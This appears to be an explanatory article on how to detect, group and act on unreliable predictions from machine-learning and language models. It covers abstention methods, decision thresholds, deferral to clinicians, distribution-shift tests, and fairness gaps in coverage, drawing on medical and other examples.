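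| Researchers tested methods, and they failed | Heatmap concentration on NIH X-rays, with an AUC-ROC of 0.484 | Check that the test included enough errors |
| A method works only on familiar inputs | Probes that fail on tasks requiring other skills | Use the method only on familiar inputs |
| No method can work with the information available | A question about a dose that omits the patient's weight | Get the missing information |

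A failed test is weak evidence that a method doesn't work if the test included few wrong answers. The AUC-ROC of an uninformative score, measured on *n* right and *m* wrong answers, has a standard deviation of about √((*m* + *n* + 1)/(12*mn*)). With 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, that is 0.07, so chance could raise an uninformative score's AUC-ROC from 0.5 to 0.63 or make a score with a true AUC-ROC of 0.63 look uninformative.

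Even a method with a formal guarantee can stop working when the inputs change. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, followed classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks into the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight went through the same shift, but their conformal hit rates fell by different amounts. Lee proposes using the most important feature's share of total feature importance as a warning sign, which developers can compute before deployment.

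In the last situation, better methods don't help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model might assume 20 kg and recommend 100 mg. A good method could detect that the weight is missing, but it couldn't separate correct guesses from wrong ones, because neither the question nor the model's internal state contains the dog's weight.

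### Learning from correct examples alone

Labels can be the missing information too. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could learn to detect a language model's false statements if it sees only true ones. They describe the problem as a game:

1. There is a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. An adversary secretly picks one world, *K*, and a set *G* of statements that the language model produces.
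2. The adversary shows the detector statements from *K* one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed. Every statement in *K* has to appear eventually.
3. At each step, the detector can check whether particular statements belong to *G* or to any world on the list. It then guesses whether *G* contains anything false.

The detector succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every guess it makes is right. It doesn't have to indicate when it has reached that point. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when a program could identify the true world from the same examples. Few lists allow this, and Angluin showed in 1980 which ones do.

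One direction of the proof is simple, because a program that has identified *K* can check the model's statements against it one by one. For the other direction, the researchers use a detector to identify the true world. They give the detector each world on the list as if it were the language model's output, then pick the first world that contains every example shown so far and no statement the detector finds false. The examples eliminate worlds that lack a true statement, and the detector eliminates worlds that contain a false one.

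A small example shows why detection can be impossible. Suppose the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either every number is true, or only the numbers up to some limit are. The model produces every number. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector guesses that the model makes no errors, which it must eventually do because every number might be true. If this happens at 50, the adversary repeats the numbers from 1 to 50 until the detector changes its guess, which it must do because 50 might be the limit. The adversary then continues from 51 in the same way. Over the whole game it shows every number, so every number is true and the model makes no errors, but the detector never stops changing its guess.

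Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. They write that no detector exists for this list, which appears to be a mistake, though the theorem doesn't depend on this example. The smallest number in each world identifies it, and the adversary has to show that number at some point, so a program that always guesses "the multiples of the smallest number so far" will settle on the right world.

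Labeled errors make detection possible if the adversary has to list every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. A detector can then guess that the model makes no errors until it sees a statement labeled false that the model produces. If such a statement exists, it will appear after a finite number of steps, so the detector succeeds on every such list. But this detector only looks up labels, and until it finds an error, the user can't tell whether the model is reliable or the relevant label hasn't appeared yet. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labeled errors are enough and what happens when some labels are wrong.

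Some of the theorem's assumptions favor the detector, which has unlimited computing time and error-free examples, so the impossibility doesn't come from practical limits. Other assumptions make the result less relevant to users. The detector must decide whether the model ever produces a false statement, while a user wants to know whether one particular answer is right. The adversary can also pair any model with any world, so nothing about the model is evidence of what is true. Real models learn from data about the real world, and their internal states often differ between right and wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation, for example, was trained almost entirely on right answers and still ranked answers well on several tasks. The theorem is a good reason to collect labeled errors, but it doesn't show that a method trained on right answers will fail on a given task.

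### When to act on a prediction

Suppose that acting on a right prediction brings a benefit *B* and acting on a wrong one costs *C*, both compared with not acting. If the precision is *p*, the expected value of acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive when *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the user should act only if

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Without a valid grouping, the user can apply this rule only to the overall precision on comparable cases, and so has to act on every prediction or on none. A valid grouping would let the user apply it to each group's precision instead.

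CheXNet's pneumonia flags were right 61% of the time in Vu and colleagues' data. In a low-stakes use, a detector with that accuracy would only move flagged X-rays up the radiologist's reading list. A right flag would get a sick patient diagnosed sooner, and a wrong flag would slightly delay someone else. If the benefit of a right flag is 3 and the harm of a wrong one is 1 (both invented values), the threshold is 1/4. Since 61% is above that threshold, the hospital should use every flag. The net gain from 100 flags is 61 × 3 − 39 × 1 = 144.

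In a high-stakes use, a flag starts treatment without a doctor's review. A correct flag saves some time, a benefit of 1. A wrong one exposes the patient to unnecessary drugs and may delay the correct diagnosis, a harm of 9. The threshold is now 90%, so the hospital should use none of the flags. Acting on 100 of them would do a net harm of 39 × 9 − 61 × 1 = 290.

Vu and colleagues argue that without groups, users might have to discard a model with high predictive power because some of its predictions are unreliable. Their CheXNet groups, with precisions of 91%, 58% and 37%, show when this would be true:

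| Threshold | Without groups | With groups |
|---|---|---|
| Below 37% | Use all flags | Use all flags |
| 37–58% | Use all flags | Use all but the unreliable group |
| 58–61% | Use all flags | Use only the reliable group |
| 61–91% | Use no flags | Use only the reliable group |
| Above 91% | Use no flags | Use no flags |

The argument holds for thresholds between 61% and 91%, where grouping saves 17% of the flags. At the high-stakes threshold of 90%, this benefit is doubtful because the sampling interval for the reliable group runs from 86% to 94%. The argument also assumes that the user has no other way to use the model safely.

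### Checking every answer

One alternative is to check each prediction before acting on it. If a check costs *R* and catches every wrong prediction, the expected value is *pB* − *R*. Checking is better than acting without a check if *R* < (1 − *p*)*C*, and better than discarding the model if *R* < *pB*. In the high-stakes example, these limits are 3.5 and 0.61, so a check that costs less than 0.61 makes the detector worth keeping, even though its flags are far too unreliable to act on alone.

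A check also has to be independent of the model. Running a program on test cases meets this condition fairly well. A second model meets it less well, but comparing models can still expose errors that a user of only one would miss. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with similar accuracy can give the same patient different predictions, and that the result for some patients depends on the random seed used in training. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models that learned from the same data can make the same mistake.

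### Narrowing the permitted inputs

A user can also restrict the model to the kinds of input it does well on. *Predictive Performance Precision Analysis in Medicine* presents MED3pa, a method that estimates a clinical model's confidence for each patient and averages these estimates over patient profiles (groups of patients with shared attributes). It then combines the individual and average estimates. A decision tree displays the profiles, so clinicians can see which patients the model handles poorly.

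On data from the same source, keeping only the most confident 93% of predictions raised sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model detects) by 14.3% and AUC-ROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, by 5.1%. These gains are large for a 7% loss of coverage, but they apply only to the patients who remain. If a model detects 70 of 100 sick patients and the restriction excludes 15 of the 30 it misses, sensitivity rises from 70% to 82%, but the model detects no additional patients. The 15 excluded patients benefit only if someone examines them in another way.

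The follow-up study combines the profiles with Detectron, a statistical test from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). The test detects changes in the inputs that may make a model perform worse, which helps developers decide when to withdraw and retrain it. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, summarizes the results on its researcher page *Olivier Lefebvre*. The researchers introduced artificial shifts in age, sex and race into hospital records for three prediction tasks. Detectron missed the age shift in the whole population but found it within specific profiles where the model had become worse. It detected the sex and race shifts in so many profiles that the results gave little indication of which patients were most affected.

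Blocking every unfamiliar input is cruder, because the model may still be right about many of them, as with the brightened photographs. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that tests on the inputs detected changes in the data well, but those changes did not always reduce performance. A measure based on the model's confidence was closely related to the decline in performance.

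### Abstaining on single predictions

Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, built a classifier that abstains unless its training data support the answer:

1. Record the network's activations for the new input at a few layers, preferably including one near the input and one near the output.
2. At each layer, find the training examples whose activations lie within a fixed distance, and note their correct labels.
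3. Combine the labels from all the layers. If any layer has no neighbors, treat the combined set as empty.
4. Report "I know" if the set contains only the label that the network predicted, "I may know" if it contains that label and others, and "I don't know" if the predicted label is missing.

The last two outcomes call for different responses. "I may know" suggests that the user needs more information to choose between known categories, while "I don't know" suggests that the input is new.

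Virani and colleagues compared this with a softmax threshold, which they had tuned to give similar coverage. They tested both methods on ordinary and adversarial images:

| Images | Method | Coverage, ordinary | Precision, ordinary | Coverage, adversarial | Precision, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Softmax threshold | 62.2% | 99.8% | 85.1% | 2.6% |
| Handwritten digits | Neighbors | 59.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | – |
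| Traffic signs | Softmax threshold | 46.6% | 100.0% | 63.1% | 6.4% |
| Traffic signs | Neighbors | 48.8% | 99.9% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

For every 1,000 ordinary digits, the neighbor method withheld about 38 of the network's 40 errors, along with 372 right answers. The softmax threshold withheld about as many errors but only 340 right answers. Of the predictions the neighbor method withheld, 91% were right. By the decision rule, withholding them is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

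The neighbor method's advantage was on the adversarial images. It rejected almost all the altered digits, but it accepted 14% of the altered traffic signs, and its predictions for those were nearly always wrong. It also must store the training data and search it for every prediction, which takes a lot of memory and computation for large networks.

### Language models that decide for themselves

A language model can abstain in words, by expressing doubt or asking for a missing detail. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in a dataset about known unknowns, but on almost none in a medical dataset. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to how often they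 abstained on unanswerable questions.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, or invented the missing details. An instruction that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many unnecessary abstentions. Small differences in these results are uncertain, because a small language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and its judgments matched human labels on only 88% of a sample.

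Most of those models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models as tool-using agents on 263 pairs of tasks that measure both acting and abstaining. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, handled just over 59% of the pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7%. Models were 21 percentage points better at acting when they should than at abstaining when they should. They were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only involved looking up information.

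Some small models also rarely abstain when given an explicit option to do so. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered only 42% to 56% of medical questions correctly when it had this option, but abstained on at most 9%. Phi-4-mini answered 33% to 41% correctly and abstained on at most 1%. A much smaller Qwen model abstained more often, on 17% to 37% of questions.

According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often answer unsolvable problems anyway. If so, developers may get better results by using a probe or a confidence threshold to decide when to withhold an answer than by relying on the model to abstain.

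### Deferring to a person

When a model abstains, someone usually has to handle the case. Suppose a person would be right with probability *q* and costs *R* per case. Acting on the model's prediction has an expected value of *p*(*B* + *C*) − *C*, and acting on the person's decision has an expected value of *q*(*B* + *C*) − *C* − *R*. Deferring to the person is therefore better when (*q* − *p*)(*B* + *C*) > *R*. Both probabilities have to refer to the same cases. If doctors are right 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time on cases where the model abstains, the user should set *q* to 0.8.

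*Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* evaluates a model that uses data from an electronic health record system to predict which patients with chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a blood cancer, are at risk of infection or will need treatment. The study measures performance by a correlation between predictions and outcomes that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.457 for all predictions and 0.715 for those made with high confidence. On another, with 1,099 patients, it was 0.289 for all predictions and 0.500 for high-confidence ones.

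But only 25% of the predictions for those 1,099 patients had high confidence, which would leave doctors to assess about 820 patients without a trusted prediction. Among 31 patients whose records included two key markers, the stage of the disease and a genetic test, 83% of predictions had high confidence. The sample is small, but it suggests that filling in missing test results could help more than scoring the predictions better. These figures don't show whether deferral improved patients' care, because they measure the quality of the predictions.

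### Collecting errors and replacing the model

Labeled errors are hardest to collect when a model is accurate. Finding 100 errors by checking random answers takes about 250 answers from a model that is wrong 39% of the time, but 2,500 from one that is wrong 4% of the time.

Routine logging can spread out this work. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) analyzes 223,840 logged predictions for 212 patients from a model that warns of circulatory failure. The predictions get worse as the patient's last blood lactate measurement gets older. A hospital could group predictions by the age of that measurement without access to the model's internal state. However, the log contains about 1,000 predictions per patient, so it provides far less independent evidence than its size suggests. The analysis accounts for this by resampling whole patients to estimate uncertainty.

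Replacing the model makes sense when its precision is below the threshold, checking its predictions takes too much time or money, and the collected errors show no usable pattern. Developers should test the replacement on the old model's successes as well as its failures, since a model with higher average accuracy can still be wrong about patients the old model got right.

### Models that learn where they are reliable

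A replacement could also have a reliability estimate built in. Bi (2026), in *Decomposing A Neural Learner*, trains two networks together. One predicts the answer *y* from the input *x*. The other estimates *w*(*x*), the chance that the input contains any information about the answer. The model's overall probability for an answer is

*p*(*y*|*x*) = *w*(*x*) *p*₁(*y*|*x*) + (1 − *w*(*x*)) *p*₀(*y*),

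where *p*₁ comes from the first network and *p*₀ is a fixed set of probabilities for cases in which the input is uninformative.

The training cases aren't labeled as informative or not, so the procedure alternates between two steps. It first estimates the chance that each case's answer came from the informative part. Suppose *w* is 0.6 and *p*₀ gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If the first network gives that answer 0.9, the chance is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.20), or 73%. If the first network gives it only 0.1, the chance is 23%. The procedure then updates both networks, giving cases with a higher chance more weight in training the first one.

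Bi calls *w* a reliability score, but it isn't the chance that a prediction is correct. In the example with 0.9, that chance is 0.54 + 0.20, or 74%, because a prediction can also be right by luck.

On simulated data, the score recovered the regions that Bi had made predictable, and precision rose with the threshold on *w*. Overall accuracy was 62%, compared with 61% for an ordinary network, so the extra information didn't reduce performance. The simulation followed the model's assumptions, which made the test fairly easy.

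The real data were JPMorgan share prices at 15-minute intervals. The networks predicted whether the average price in the next interval would be below the current bid, above the current ask, or between them. Training data ran from April 2017 to November 2024, and test data continued to May 2026. Both the new model and an ordinary network were right 44% of the time. The first network's predictions were more than 44% accurate only when *w* was at least 0.9.

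The score also depended heavily on how Bi described the inputs. One input measured the price change from the previous interval's opening to its average, and another measured the change from its average to its close. Bi then added the change from opening to close, which can be calculated exactly from the other two. This added no information, but cases with high scores no longer had correspondingly high accuracy. Bi suggests using such changes to choose input features, but they also show that a score can be unstable even when the inputs carry the same information.

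Bi doesn't compare *w* with the ordinary network's confidence score. Chow's rejection rule implies that if that network's probabilities were exact, no other score could better choose which predictions to withhold. *w* could still help explain low confidence by showing whether the input is uninformative or lies on the boundary between two predictable classes. But the method requires continuous inputs and reliability that changes smoothly, and Bi has no proof that training converges to the right division.

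### A false sense of security

A method that detects some errors can increase the number that go uncaught if people stop checking the predictions it doesn't flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and a doctor who checks all 1,000 catches 80 of the errors, leaving 20. The hospital then adds a monitor that flags 60 of the wrong predictions, and the doctor checks only what it flags. If the doctor still catches 80% of the errors she checks, she catches 48 and 52 remain. Even if she caught all 60, 40 would remain, twice as many as before.

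The danger is greater when the inputs change, because the monitor can appear to work well. In Virani and colleagues' test, the softmax threshold accepted 62% of ordinary digits and 85% of adversarial ones. A user who tracked only coverage would have concluded that the network was doing better, even though 97% of its accepted answers on the adversarial digits were wrong. The user has to keep labeling a random sample of accepted predictions to notice this.

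### When abstention falls unevenly on people

A single confidence threshold can affect groups of people very differently. In this invented example, a hospital uses the same threshold for two groups of patients:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) | 800 (80%) |
| Wrong among accepted | 36 (5%) | 12 (15%) | 48 (6%) |

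The smaller group gets fewer predictions and a larger share of them are wrong, even though the overall figures of 80% coverage and a 6% error rate look acceptable. A stricter threshold for that group could reduce its error rate but would also withhold more of its predictions. The hospital may not notice the problem quickly, because with only 80 accepted cases, the group's true error rate could be from about 9% to 24%.

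Missing data can cause the same pattern. If the leukemia model is confident mainly about patients with complete test results, it will abstain more often at clinics that can't afford the genetic test. *A global log for medical AI* compares how well the circulatory failure model ranks patients within different sex and age groups, and measures disparity as the gap between the best and worst groups. A hospital could measure gaps in coverage the same way. It would also need to record what happens after the model abstains, since a prompt referral to a specialist may be better for a patient than a prediction, while a long wait may be worse.
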